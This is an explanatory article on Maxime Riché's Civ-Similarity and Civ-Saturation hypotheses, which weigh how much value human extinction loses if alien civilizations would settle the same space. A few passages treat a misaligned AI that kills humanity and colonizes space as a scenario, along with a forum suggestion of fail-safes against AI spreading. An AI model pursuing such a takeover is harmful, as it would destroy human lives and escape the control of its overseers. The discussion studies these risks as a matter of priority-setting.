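# Maxime Riché's Civ-Similarity hypothesis: alien civilizations and the priority of preventing human extinction

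## The question, Riché's claim and the rival views

The Civ-Similarity hypothesis is a claim about how much good alien civilizations would do with the matter and energy they control, compared with a civilization descended from humans. Maxime Riché, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2025 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion websites for people interested in AI risk and effective altruism (the attempt to work out how to do the most good). It is half of his answer to the question of how much is lost if humanity dies out and aliens later settle the space that humanity would have settled.

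Human extinction would kill billions of people, which is a disaster on any of the views below. The views differ on how much worse the loss of humanity's future makes it. Longtermists give most weight to the far future because it could hold vastly more lives than the present. Impartial longtermists also give human values no special weight for being human. For them, human survival matters mainly because of what our descendants might do with billions of stars. If another civilization will reach those stars anyway, human survival may matter much less.

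### Three hypotheses

A space-faring civilization, or SFC, is a biological or artificial civilization that spreads through space and takes control of the resources there. Riché uses "extinction" to mean that intelligent life from Earth dies out altogether. If a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not want, kills all humans and then spreads across the galaxy, Earth has still produced an SFC, so this does not count as extinction.

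The opening post of the series, Riché (2025), *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, sets out three hypotheses:

- Civ-Saturation: when making decisions, we should assume that other SFCs will eventually take most of the resources humanity's SFC would have taken, if humanity's never exists.
- Civ-Similarity: humanity's SFC would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as other SFCs.
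- Existence Neutrality: both of the above. Whether humanity creates an SFC then matters little compared with how good that SFC would be.

The two parts combine as a product. Let s be the share of humanity's would-be resources that others take if humanity is absent. Let v be the expected value they get from a unit of resources, divided by what humanity's SFC would get from it. If both futures have positive value, a future without a human SFC is worth s × v times as much as a future with one, and extinction loses the remaining fraction, 1 − s × v. Riché calls the product the Existence Neutrality ratio and uses 0.75 for it, based on an s of 0.84, derived from earlier models of how common civilizations are, and a v of 0.9, which is a guess. If s is zero, extinction loses all the value of the future with a human SFC. If v is well above one, the future without a human SFC might be worth more.

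Civ-Similarity is the hypothesis that human and alien civilizations would produce similar expected value per unit of resources, given how little we know about how human or alien ancestry affects the far future. It does not claim that aliens share our values. Expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Two sealed lottery tickets may turn out to be worth very different sums, but a buyer who knows nothing about either should pay the same for both. When a reader objected that people have some control over the human future and none over what aliens do, Riché replied that control was irrelevant. Because the comparison is per unit of resources, a small alien civilization and a large human one can satisfy the hypothesis.

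### Decision theories and copies

Civ-Saturation depends on a choice of decision theory, which is an odd thing for a question about aliens to turn on.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. You ignore anything your choice is evidence for but does not cause.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. If someone who reasons just as you do faces the same choice far away, your decision is evidence about theirs, and under EDT you count that evidence even though no signal passes between you.

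The limiting case is an exact copy of you, identical down to the position of every particle, who lives in another part of a very large universe and chooses as you do. If such copies exist, there are far more of them in worlds where civilizations are common than where civilizations are rare.

So anyone who takes responsibility for their copies' choices has much more influence in crowded worlds, and has reason to plan for those worlds. Riché's minimal assumption is causal decision theory (CDT) plus control over one's exact copies. The case is much weaker without that control, and Riché concedes that Civ-Saturation may be "pretty incorrect" on plain CDT.

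### Survival first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic case for putting survival first in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Stars are burning now, and their energy could support enormous numbers of people if a civilization were there to use it. Every year of delay in settling space therefore costs a great many possible lives. One might expect the lesson to be that we should hurry. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of even several million years forfeits only a sliver of the total, while extinction forfeits all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. (Existential risks include extinction and also any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as takeover by a misaligned AI. Riché's quarrel is with the priority of extinction in particular.)

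Resources are wasted, as Bostrom's title has it, only if no other civilization would use them. Riché acknowledges in his introduction that Existence Neutrality "somewhat contradicts" Bostrom's argument. The two conflict because Bostrom treats s as roughly zero in his calculations.

Defenders of survival can answer that s is probably close to zero. A column in Common Dreams (2021) raises the worry that someone else will populate the Milky Way if we do not, and responds with Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of anyone. The column cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the most likely explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Karnofsky relied on a 2018 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Kelleher (2018), in *We May Be All Alone in the Known Universe*, reported the paper's conclusion that humans are quite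 likely the only civilization in the observable universe.

Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, co-wrote that paper. In 2023 William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, pressed him on why his work on humanity's long-run prospects left aliens out. Ord gave two reasons. First, he thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the affectable universe, the part that anything setting out from Earth could ever influence. Second, several civilizations might interact in many ways, and there is no obvious best way to model this. He also granted that aliens were "quite a plausible possibility" and that some of the simpler cases deserved analysis.

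Bostrom's calculation needs a stronger premise than "probably alone", because any real chance of alien neighbours reduces the loss from extinction. For someone who counts only their own causal effects, the reduction may be small. Humanity has the most to gain in an empty universe, so empty worlds dominate the calculation even if they are only somewhat more probable than crowded ones. Counting the choices of humanity's copies as well gives crowded worlds more weight. Riché and Ord could therefore agree on how probable each kind of world is and still disagree about which kind to bet on.

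### A human future over an alien one

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that even if aliens would otherwise colonize space, we should prefer that humans, or whatever humans become, get there first. They considered two kinds of successor: another technological species that might evolve on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years the planet has left, and extraterrestrials that might arrive. They admitted that we can only guess whether either would be kinder or more cooperative than we are.

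Their argument does not depend on the guess. It starts from reflected preferences, the preferences we would have after careful thought. These plausibly depend on human culture and brain structure, so they will overlap more with the preferences of our descendants than with those of aliens. Future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world to their preferences, so even a modest overlap with ours could make a large difference to outcomes. We should therefore prefer the civilization whose preferences overlap more with ours.

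How convincing this argument is depends on one's view of ethics. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote in 2019 about how often civilizations might meet, thought it had force if moral anti-realism is true, meaning there are no moral facts for every species to discover. In that case, other humans are more likely than aliens to share your values simply because you are human. But he also expected some convergence among goals, and could not say how strong the effect was. Impartial longtermists have a further reason to resist the argument because, on Riché's reading, someone who values a thing only because humans value it has a matching reason to value what aliens value because aliens value it.

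### Quality before survival

Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a long reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021. On aliens, he observed that we have a sample of one, and it is ambiguous. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also built factory farms, committed genocides, and shown an unusual degree of planned aggression for a primate. If impartial altruism grows out of cooperation and reflection, evolution might give other species about as much concern for suffering as we have. If it is an accident of particular cultures, there is less reason to expect it elsewhere, though common economic pressures may produce such cultures. Civilizations with goals unrelated to ours would create less of what we value but also less of what we abhor. DiGiovanni concluded from this uncertainty that we should work on making future lives better, given that they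 exist, and not try to change the probability of extinction in either direction. He explicitly said that nobody should try to make extinction more likely.

Maxwell Tabarrok reached a similar view through a thought experiment. Derek Parfit had compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the last war destroys the whole future. In Tabarrok (2022), *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, an astronomer finds city lights on a nearby planet. If civilizations are that common, another one fills the gap we leave, and the large difference Parfit saw between the two wars mostly disappears. Tabarrok recognized that one could still favour humans if they create more value per unit of energy, and thought this less arbitrary than loyalty to one's planet.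 But he expected humans to be close to average.

One reader answered that a little doubt is enough to break the tie. Even someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that utilitarian values are peculiar to humans has some reason to favour the human future, unless another reason favours aliens. This seems right, and it supports a v below one. But it doesn't show that v is far below one, and priorities depend on the size of the gap.

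Tabarrok thought longtermists could fairly assume that life is rare until somebody finds evidence to the contrary. MacAskill went further in the 2023 exchange with Ord. He suggested that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving if *Homo sapiens* disappears, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the systems we would have settled. One could also hold that what they did there would have similar value to what we would have done. Preventing extinction would then change how interstellar resources are used but hardly affect whether they are used. He added that this way of thinking draws attention to neglected options, such as trying to ensure that if alignment fails, the AI doesn't promote suffering, which would be far worse than promoting something worthless.

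One can doubt the priority of survival without considering aliens. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, and that this holds under a wider range of moral views than the utilitarianism Bostrom mainly considered.

Riché takes the intuition from these writers and tries to make it possible to estimate. By Riché's account, earlier work had modelled how common civilizations are but had not compared how valuable they would be, so the series splits the question into s and v and examines each. Longtermists have mostly tried to raise the probability that humanity creates an SFC *and* that it is aligned, which for Riché means that it pursues some ideal moral value and is able to promote it. If Existence Neutrality holds, they should instead try to raise the probability that the SFC is aligned *given* that humanity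 creates one. The ordinary reasons for preventing nuclear war and pandemics, which concern people alive now and in the near future, would still apply.

### No verdict

Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, reviewed the considerations in 2015 and found that they conflicted. He thought humans are unusually compassionate among animals, so a random replacement would probably be less so, and he considered bonobos, chimpanzees and killer whales as examples. But minds built on a human model might suffer in ways we recognise as suffering, so a human future might contain more of what we count as suffering. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to colonize space would have had to learn to cooperate first. Tomasik answered that it might have kept the peace through authoritarian rule, or through fierce loyalty only within the group. Competition among more civilizations for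 the same region could also be dangerous. He leaned slightly towards humans on compassion. On whether we should colonize space, he said only that the answer becomes less obvious if others would do it anyway.

An astrobiologist commenting on Riché's introduction thought it reckless to let guesses about alien life direct what might be millions of dollars, and preferred to plan for our own civilization and its descendants and leave aliens out. Another commenter pointed out that distrusting our best guess about aliens doesn't justify setting their contribution to zero. If we really are clueless, we have no grounds for calling any intervention that affects extinction risk good or bad on balance.

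Riché replied that uncertainty supports the hypotheses. Riché argued from the mediocrity principle, by which we should assume that we are typical unless we have evidence that we are unusual. The less we know about how human ancestry affects a civilization, the closer the two expected values should then be, which puts v close to one. The sceptic starts from the same ignorance but gives v no value, and might object that not knowing how alien ancestry affects the far future justifies "equal" no more than "worse". Much of what follows depends on which of these inferences is justified.

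### The series

Before writing the series, Riché asked on a forum what would follow for AI safety if aliens were common enough to leave few resources unused and produced about as much value as we would. One answer already contained a main conclusion of the later posts. On those assumptions, an AI that takes over and colonizes space would be much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone, because the AI would also keep aliens from using that space. Developers should therefore build in fail-safes to stop an AI from spreading.

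The introduction, published on 21 February 2025, presented the posts as preliminary results of a research project for which Riché was seeking funding. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) planned nine parts. Parts 2 to 5 cover Civ-Saturation, with a review of models of how common SFCs are, a method for weighing possible worlds in a decision, a set of formal measures, and the 84% estimate. Part 6 argues for Civ-Similarity, and part 9 works out the consequences. Riché timed parts 5, 6 and 9 for a debate week on the EA Forum about whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive, and published the last of them on 20 March.

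Parts 7 and 8 were meant to explain why further progress was feasible and to describe the research project. Neither was out by October 2025, and neither appears on Riché's EA Forum page. By that October, the seven published posts had drawn two comments in total on LessWrong and more discussion on the EA Forum. A later post on Riché's EA Forum page concerns inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models. Riché repeated the conclusion in a LessWrong comment in March 2026, but the case for Civ-Similarity still depends mainly on one post, and the fuller study meant to test it has not appeared.

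## Would other civilizations take the resources?

Riché's value of 0.84 for s is the expected share of humanity's would-be resources that others would take in its absence, averaged over many possible worlds. The number is in the title of the fifth post of the series, and the text calls Civ-Saturation "84% representative of reality", which is easy to misread as an 84% chance that the hypothesis is true. The value of s would be 0.84 if aliens were certain to take 84% of the space humanity would have settled, but also if they had an 84% chance of taking all of it and a 16% chance of taking none.

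### How crowded is crowded enough?

In Riché's simplest model, the share of humanity's territory that other SFCs would recover without humanity depends on their density. SFCs start at random places at the same moment and expand at the speed of light. If an average of D SFCs could reach any given point, the chance that none reaches it is e^(−D), which is also the share of humanity's territory that would stay empty. Others would recover about 1% of the territory at D = 0.01, 63% at D = 1, and 95% at D = 3.

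The universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full as D rises from 0.01 to 3 SFCs per reachable universe. Our uncertainty about D spans a far wider range, so most possible worlds are either nearly empty or nearly full. The answer therefore depends mainly on how much weight we give each kind.

Civilizations would start at different times. A latecomer would find most of the space taken, and the space it still reached first would often be space that no one else would ever have reached. If humanity were the last SFC to appear, everything it took would go unused without it, even if other SFCs had taken everything else.

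### Weighing the worlds

Since we don't know which world we are in, Riché averages over them:

s = 1 − (sum of P × W × L) / (sum of P × W)

Here P is the probability of a world, L is the share of humanity's resources that would be lost in that world if humanity never spread, and W measures how much our choice affects in that world. Riché calls P × W the decision-relevance of the world. For someone who wants to maximize total value, W is roughly the amount of resources that will end up with the descendants of everyone whose choice they count as their own.

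An invented example with two equally likely worlds shows how much depends on W. In the empty world, there is one copy of you, whose descendants take 100 units of resources, and nobody would recover any of those units. In the crowded world, there are 100 copies of you, each copy's descendants take 5 units, and others would recover 90% of those units.

With the same aliens and the same probabilities, the share of resources that others recover depends on what you count. If you count only your own resources, the worlds get weights of 100 and 5, and others recover 4.5 units out of 105, or about 4%. If you count the resources of all your copies, the weights are 100 and 500, and others recover 450 units out of 600, or 75%.

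EDT, or CDT with control over your copies added, gives the larger number. So does plain CDT combined with the self-indication assumption, though Riché's contrast between CDT and EDT can make this easy to miss. Under that assumption, your own existence makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in your position that it contains. Someone reasoning this way would think the crowded world 100 times as probable as the empty one, count only their own 5 units there, and still arrive at 75%.

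Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) explains that, for people who care about total value, the self-indication assumption always leads to the same actions as keeping one's original probabilities and choosing on behalf of all one's copies. So the low figures for CDT apply to people who reject both the self-indication assumption and control over copies.

### The limit set by an empty sky

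Counting copies of you favors more crowded universes, but only up to a point, because an exact copy of you must also see no aliens. In a very crowded universe, other civilizations would already have occupied nearly every place where one like ours might have arisen, leaving few places for such copies.

Finnveden estimated that about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets have been near enough and old enough for a civilization from any of them to have reached the Milky Way by now. If N is this number and f is the chance that such a planet produces an SFC, the probability that none of them did is (1 − f)^N, or roughly e^(−Nf). The number of our copies is proportional to f. The product of the two is therefore proportional to f × e^(−Nf), which is largest at f = 1/N, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

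Copies of us are scarce below that value, and above it, it quickly becomes too improbable that we would see no other civilizations. Finnveden's full calculation peaks at almost the same value, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The most weight goes to worlds where other civilizations are on their way but could easily not have arrived yet.

### Finnveden's 64%

Finnveden started from the probability distributions in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the paper behind the view that we are probably alone, but made life less likely. His median was one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, compared with a median of one per planet in the original.

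Next he simulated how civilizations would spread. He used about 100,000 points to represent roughly 400 billion galaxies, and ran the simulation from the Big Bang until the universe was about 60 billion years old, when hardly any new planets form. Civilizations expanded at 80% of the speed of light, and the first to reach a galaxy kept it.

Humanity is the first to reach, on average, about 5% of the universe accessible to it. This average weights each possible world by the number of copies of humanity it contains. Without humanity, other civilizations would eventually reach 64% of that space, leaving 36% empty. At the median density of civilizations, humanity gets only 0.5%, and others would recover nearly all of it. The average share recovered is lower because each copy of humanity gets far more space in worlds where civilizations are sparser.

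When Finnveden varied the speed of travel, the time intelligence takes to evolve and the history of planet formation, the recovered share ranged from 49% to 81%. In the comments, he said he had little confidence in his exact density but was much more willing to believe that the share was between 30% and 95%. One reader trusted the density only to within a few orders of magnitude, and said that most of the expected value might still come from scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens. In that case, s would be well below 64%.

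He also calculated that if alien civilizations are as valuable as ours, preventing extinction is worth 36% of what it would be worth if we gave aliens no value. In this sense, Riché's result is a larger version of one from six years earlier.

### Cook's 84%

Riché takes his preferred number from Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Robin Hanson and colleagues call civilizations "grabby" if they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control.

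Cook models the origin of intelligence in more detail than Finnveden does, as a series of steps that evolution has to complete. Some steps allow only one attempt. A planet can attempt others repeatedly, but the hardest of these would take much longer on average than the planet stays habitable. If a planet must complete n of these hard steps, its chance of having done so grows roughly as the n-th power of the time available, so intelligence tends to appear late if at all. Before counting copies or considering what we see in the sky, Cook gave about a 50% chance that a volume the size of the observable universe contains, on average, less than one intelligent civilization.

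If they count copies, total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, should act as if there will be around 40 grabby civilizations in the region we could ever affect. They should give only 0.2% of the weight to the possibility that we are alone in the observable universe.

Resources matter here as well as numbers. In Cook's simulations, observations like ours were most likely in a world with about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, where ours would get 0.1% of its future light cone (everything that light leaving Earth now could reach). Cook's example of a world worth betting on has only about 150, and ours would get 31%. Riché got a recovered share of 90% when he weighted worlds by the number of copies alone, and 84% when he weighted them by the resources the copies' descendants take.

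Riché read these shares off Cook's published graphs. For the resource-weighted share, he first estimated by eye that about 18% of humanity's resources would be lost without humanity. He then measured areas in pixels and got 16%, which leaves 84% that other civilizations would take. Nobody has rerun the model to check the average.

| Whose resources count | Recovered share, Finnveden | Recovered share, Cook |
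|---|---|---|
| Your own only (plain CDT) | at most about 1% | at most about 50% |
| Yours and your exact copies' | 64% | 84% |

The CDT figures are rougher still. Riché took the probability that there are fewer than about three SFCs per reachable universe, 99% for Finnveden and 50% for Cook, as the minimum share of resources lost. But in his simple model, others recover most of the resources at densities between one and three, so the figures do not set strict upper limits on the share recovered. However, a lone civilization gets more resources than one with neighbours, so CDT gives extra weight to otherwise empty worlds, which should make the true share recovered lower.

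Riché calls the 64% conservative, mainly because Finnveden is pessimistic about the origin of life. That pessimism greatly affects the top row of the table but barely affects the bottom one. When Finnveden changed his median from one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to one per planet, the median f rose from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The gap between 64% and 84% probably has more to do with timing. Finnveden assumed that civilizations typically take as long to appear as ours did, about 4.55 billion years, which places humanity fairly late among them. When he assumed that planets form later and intelligence takes longer to appear, he got 81%, close to Cook's estimate. He also found that counting copies favours late planet formation by a factor of about 7.5. Unless the astronomical evidence against late formation is strong, 64% is likely to be somewhat low by his own method.

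### Do the copies exist, and should they count?

The universe appears to be flat or nearly so, which suggests it is infinite or very large. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that an identical copy of you lives about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. The observable universe is about 10²⁷ metres across.

Riché argues that exact copies of you exist if the universe is infinite. They should also exist in a finite universe if it is large enough and its initial conditions take discrete values, but not if some of those conditions vary continuously. However, someone who differs from you by the position of one electron will presumably make the same choice, so the absence of exact copies seems to be a weaker objection than it looks. If your reasons for taking responsibility for exact copies are good, they seem to cover near-copies too.

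It is harder to say whether you should take that responsibility at all. Riché suggests that you don't have to be sure. If you add up your impact under CDT and under EDT, the EDT part will dominate because it counts so many more agents. He admits that this is not fully rigorous. The same reasoning could also lead you to follow almost any decision theory on which your choices affect enough agents, even if you thought the theory was very unlikely to be right.

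Riché would go further and count near-copies in civilizations that arose at other times, or even the SFC Shapers, the few agents in each civilization who largely determine what its SFC does. He expects this to raise s above 84%, though nobody has calculated it, because these agents need not see an empty sky, so very crowded worlds would keep their weight. But the neighbours who are supposed to take our resources would then be among the agents whose choices are correlated with ours. If we all neglect survival together, fewer of them will be around to take anything. Exact copies don't raise this problem, because they live too far apart to be neighbours.

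The result also depends on aiming for the largest total wellbeing. For an average utilitarian, who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who exists, one civilization matters less when there are many others. Cook found that an average utilitarian who counts copies should give 89% of the weight to the possibility that we are alone in the observable universe, with a range of 70% to 94% depending on the starting assumptions. Good opportunities for trade between civilizations could reverse this.

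This is awkward for Riché because total utilitarianism has trouble with the infinite universe that guarantees copies. If total value is already infinite, no action seems to change it. Cook notes that some proposed solutions look more like averaging. Even a total utilitarian should act as if the universe is empty if civilizations that meet are likely enough to fight, because fighting destroys resources in Cook's model of conflict.

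### Does more uncertainty help?

Riché argues that wider uncertainty about alien life strengthens Civ-Saturation, provided the uncertainty is spread fairly evenly over a range that includes one SFC per reachable universe. This is Riché's answer to the objection that we know far too little about alien life to trust any of these distributions.

Assuming that copies count, he is right. Extra probability on extremely crowded or extremely empty worlds makes little difference, because the empty sky rules out the crowded ones and the empty ones contain so few copies. At f = 10⁻¹⁷ there are ten trillion times as many copies as at f = 10⁻³⁰, so a biologist would need extraordinary confidence that life is rare to overturn the result. Some readers will find this reassuring, while others will distrust a method whose answer almost no discovery about the origin of life could change. Under plain CDT the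 argument fails, because every empty world counts in full.

### A second chance for Earth

If humans went extinct, another civilization might also arise on Earth and use our resources. The planet will probably stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and Riché thinks it plausible that intelligence would evolve again, because evolution seems to tend towards larger brains and a greater capacity to evolve. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, citing Powell, doubts that it would. The chance also depends on the type of catastrophe, since much less evolution would be needed after a pandemic that killed only humans, leaving apes and crows alive, than after a catastrophe that destroyed all complex life.

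Riché left this possibility out of the 84%, but it may matter most to people who reject the argument from copies, because it applies even in a universe without aliens and under plain CDT. The main drawback is delay. As space expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, and Finnveden calculated that a civilization starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume we can. At a steady rate of decline, a delay of one billion years would reduce the reachable volume by about a sixth. By this rough calculation, a 50% chance that a successor appears after a billion years would give an s of about 0.4, far above 1%.

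### Resources that run down

Aliens might reach our part of space long after we would have, perhaps up to 40 billion years later, and many stars will have burned out by then. In an openly speculative estimate, Riché gave a 50% chance that the most important resources are dark energy, dark matter or free gas, which decay slowly or not at all. He gave another 20% chance that Earth would produce a successor soon enough for decay not to matter. In the remaining 30% of cases, he assumed that about 20% of the resources would be lost. The average loss is then 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

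Nobody knows how to extract useful energy from dark energy, so the 50% is generous. But even if we drop both favourable cases and apply the 20% loss throughout, s is still about 67%. Decay would have to be much worse than Riché guesses to matter as much as whether we count copies.

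## Would other civilizations use the resources as well?

Other civilizations can make up for our absence only if they do something worthwhile with the resources they take. Riché's current guess for v is 0.95 to 0.99, meaning that other SFCs would produce 95% to 99% as much expected value per unit of resources as humanity would. He uses a slightly more cautious 0.9 in his calculations. His 50% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.05, and his 80% interval from 0.25 to 2. He estimated these numbers without a model, after spending about a hundred hours on the question.

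### What ignorance can show

In *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), Riché starts from the mediocrity principle and asks what could move us away from it. To predict that humanity's SFC would do better than others, we would have to know that humans are unusual in some respect and how that trait affects what a civilization does over billions of years. Riché thinks we know almost nothing about how such traits affect a civilization over that time. His open questions include what we should value, what consciousness is, how a species' evolutionary history shapes its later values, and whether those values stay stable after it spreads.

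An invented example shows how this could keep v close to one. Suppose every future is either good or worthless, and the average civilization has a 50% chance of a good one. Compassionate founders have a 52% chance and callous founders 48%. If we are 75% sure that humans are on the compassionate side, our chance is 51%, and v is 50/51, or 0.98. If compassion matters much more, and the chances are 70% and 30%, our chance is 60% and v is 0.83.

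Suppose we have no idea which pair of numbers is right and give each a probability of one half. Our chance of a good future is then 55.5%, and v is 0.90. The human advantage remains even though we're unsure *how much* compassion matters, because the average of a small advantage and a large one is still an advantage. Being unsure whether a trait helps or hurts is different, and brings v back to one. For instance, compassionate founders might more often lose control to ruthless rivals.

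This makes the argument from uncertainty weaker than Riché's summary of it suggests, but it also answers a common worry that tiny differences between founders might grow chaotically into enormous differences between civilizations. If nobody can predict the direction of those differences, the expected values stay the same. Similarly, we give heads and tails equal odds even though a coin toss is very sensitive to how the thumb moves.

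### Seven contests

Even if founders matter a lot, v will be near one if founders everywhere are very similar. Many writers on alien minds expect them to be very different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a species that cared above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Riché answers that most imaginable aliens are irrelevant, because we should consider only those who found SFCs and give more weight to those whose descendants take more resources.

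These founders are the SFC Shapers, whom Riché defines as the smallest group within a civilization whose characteristics give you 80% of the predictive power you would get from knowing the characteristics of everyone in it. On Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is more spread out. (The definition doesn't tell us how much predictive power there is to begin with, and 80% of very little is very little.)

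Riché thinks that seven successive contests select the Shapers, with the leaders in each taking most of the prize.

| Competitors | Likely winners, according to Riché |
|---|---|
| Biochemistries | Life based on carbon and water |
| Planets | Planets that stay habitable for billions of years while conditions fluctuate |
| Species | Large-brained, land-dwelling social predators that accumulate culture |
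| Regions | Places with large populations, plentiful energy and easy transport early on |
| Political organizations | Countries whose cultures favour science, efficiency and economic freedom |
| Companies | Large organizations that sell digital products |
| Individuals | People with the most influence over the first superintelligent AIs |

In the first contest, Riché expects the rates at which different biochemistries produce SFCs to differ by many orders of magnitude, since each rate is a product of many uncertain factors. A life form with a much higher rate would also tend to produce SFCs earlier, and they would occupy space before their rivals began. He guesses that life based on carbon and water wins this contest, because its elements are abundant, carbon bonds are stable but not too stable, and water is a good solvent.

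Riché's evidence for the spread is that estimates of how often civilizations arise are uncertain by 40 to 100 orders of magnitude. But that range describes our uncertainty about a single rate. Two biochemistries could have nearly equal rates, even if we know neither rate, if the main obstacle is a later step that both have to pass.

Competition between species is easier to accept. The first species clever enough to accumulate technology spreads into the most productive niches and leaves little room for a second. It then either builds an SFC or dies out quickly by evolutionary standards. Founders should therefore be among the first species on their planets to meet the minimum requirements. Riché points out that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the other *Homo* species in this way.

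The assumptions are much more specific by the sixth contest. Riché assumes that SFCs come about through AI, and that AI requires huge amounts of computing power. A company selling digital products can serve one more customer at almost no cost, and its products often become more useful as more people use them, so a few early winners grow very rich. They can afford to build advanced AI, and their habits shape the people who build it. Riché expects those people to be intelligent, wealthy, cooperative at work and scientifically minded, and the influential figures around them to often seek power or status.

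The list of likely winners sounds a lot like one industry in one country in the early twenty-first century. Since Earth is the only example, the list would look like that whether or not aliens resemble us. Riché says that the contests vary greatly in strength, that the one between regions may be among the weaker ones, and that he has not tried to measure any of them.

Another difficulty is that the contests reward speed and power, so we can infer more from them about what founders can do than about what they want. Two equally rich and capable groups of founders might disagree completely about whether the suffering of an animal or a digital mind matters.

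### Why aliens might cooperate

Riché's case for similar *values* depends more on convergent evolution, in which similar pressures independently produce similar traits. Any animal that has to eat and avoid injury benefits from something like pleasure and pain. A species that builds cities also has to solve cooperation problems whose structure does not depend on its chemistry.

Game theory gives the clearest case. In a single exchange, a cheat does best. If the same two partners may meet again and can remember what happened, helping each other can leave both better off. The biologist Martin Nowak, whose 2006 paper Riché cites, gives the condition for this as w > c/b, where w is the probability of another meeting, c is what the helper gives up and b is what the partner gains. If the helper gives up one unit and the partner gains three, cooperation can last when the chance of meeting again is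 above one third. Nowak describes four other routes to cooperation, through kinship, reputation, social networks and competition between groups.

Economics adds similar pressures. Large shared projects fail if too many people take the benefits without contributing, so societies that punish free riders should do better. Delegation works best when agents are honest and accountable. Riché suggests that such pressures would lead many species towards norms of fairness and reciprocity.

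I expect these pressures to work as he describes among beings that can return a favour or retaliate, but to do much less for those who can't. Humans developed reciprocity, markets and courts, but they also developed factory farming. If most minds in the far future are digital and under someone else's complete control, how they are treated will depend on the values that reciprocity constrains least.

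Some civilizations also fail before they spread. Riché sorts the possible causes into destruction, economic decline and loss of intelligence. A society that invents engineered pathogens but cooperates badly is more likely to destroy itself, so survivors should be somewhat more cooperative than average. He thinks these failures filter civilizations much less than the contests do.

The two supports are stronger together because a large gap in value requires both that humans differ from other founders and that the difference predictably affects the outcome. Riché also makes a fairly modest claim, that founders are more constrained than people think, and he doesn't expect them to share our exact values. But his post doesn't review the arguments against similarity.

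### Steering the human future

Several of them came up in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion among philosophers and researchers that Toby Tremlett organized on the EA Forum on 17 March 2025, the day before Riché published the post. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, was the reader who objected that people can steer the human future but not alien ones. He added that the best futures are far better than middling ones.

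Riché replied that control was irrelevant. John answered that he had understood the hypothesis and that his point was about how widely the possible futures vary and which of them he could influence.

Riché is right that, by definition, the expected value of the human future already includes any benefit from people steering it well. Aliens will steer their future too. The control John describes gives humanity an advantage only if humans steer toward better things than aliens do, or steer more successfully, and whether they do is the question we started with.

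John's point about middling futures is a bigger problem for Riché. "Power Laws of Value" argues that a few possible uses of matter are worth many orders of magnitude more than nearly everything else people like. You could arrange 86 billion neurons as one human, 430 rats or 86 billion nematodes, and one of these is probably vastly more valuable than the other two. Future technology would allow far more options. In the symposium, John guessed that a space-faring civilization from Earth would achieve around 0.0001% of all possible value, because our descendants would mostly make copies of human minds or digital slaves.

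If that is true, v is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and a small difference in the odds of hitting the target could change it greatly. Suppose human ancestry raises those odds from one in a billion to one in a million. Both civilizations would almost certainly miss, but v would be about 0.001. But John gives little reason to think that human ancestry helps this much. He suspects that at most a handful of living people share his exact values. When MacAskill pressed him on the odds, John sketched a scenario in which people with values like his end up with 1/600 of the resources, over a thousand times his original share. He said he was making the numbers up.

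Forethought also considered whether the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, and concluded that this doesn't give enough reason to divide likely futures into extremely good and nearly worthless ones. If value is spread more evenly, moderate differences between founders affect v less.

John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché answered that alien civilizations, like ours, still have a chance of aligning their AIs with good values, whereas with a misaligned AI that chance has already been lost.

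### Comparing ourselves with a random civilization

MacAskill was more sympathetic to the mediocrity principle, and made what I think is the best objection to how Riché uses it. Suppose the human future has value V, and that if we all worked on it we could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. It seems arbitrary to assign aliens V rather than V+ or V−. He thought we should instead ask how our prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilization. If we can change the value of our future, we should be able to form a reasonable view about whether we are well above or below average.

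Riché replied that the choice is probably unimportant while the values are close (a relative difference of less than about 1%). The difference might become large if we were much more certain of our effects, for example as the operators choosing the moral values of the first superintelligent AI.

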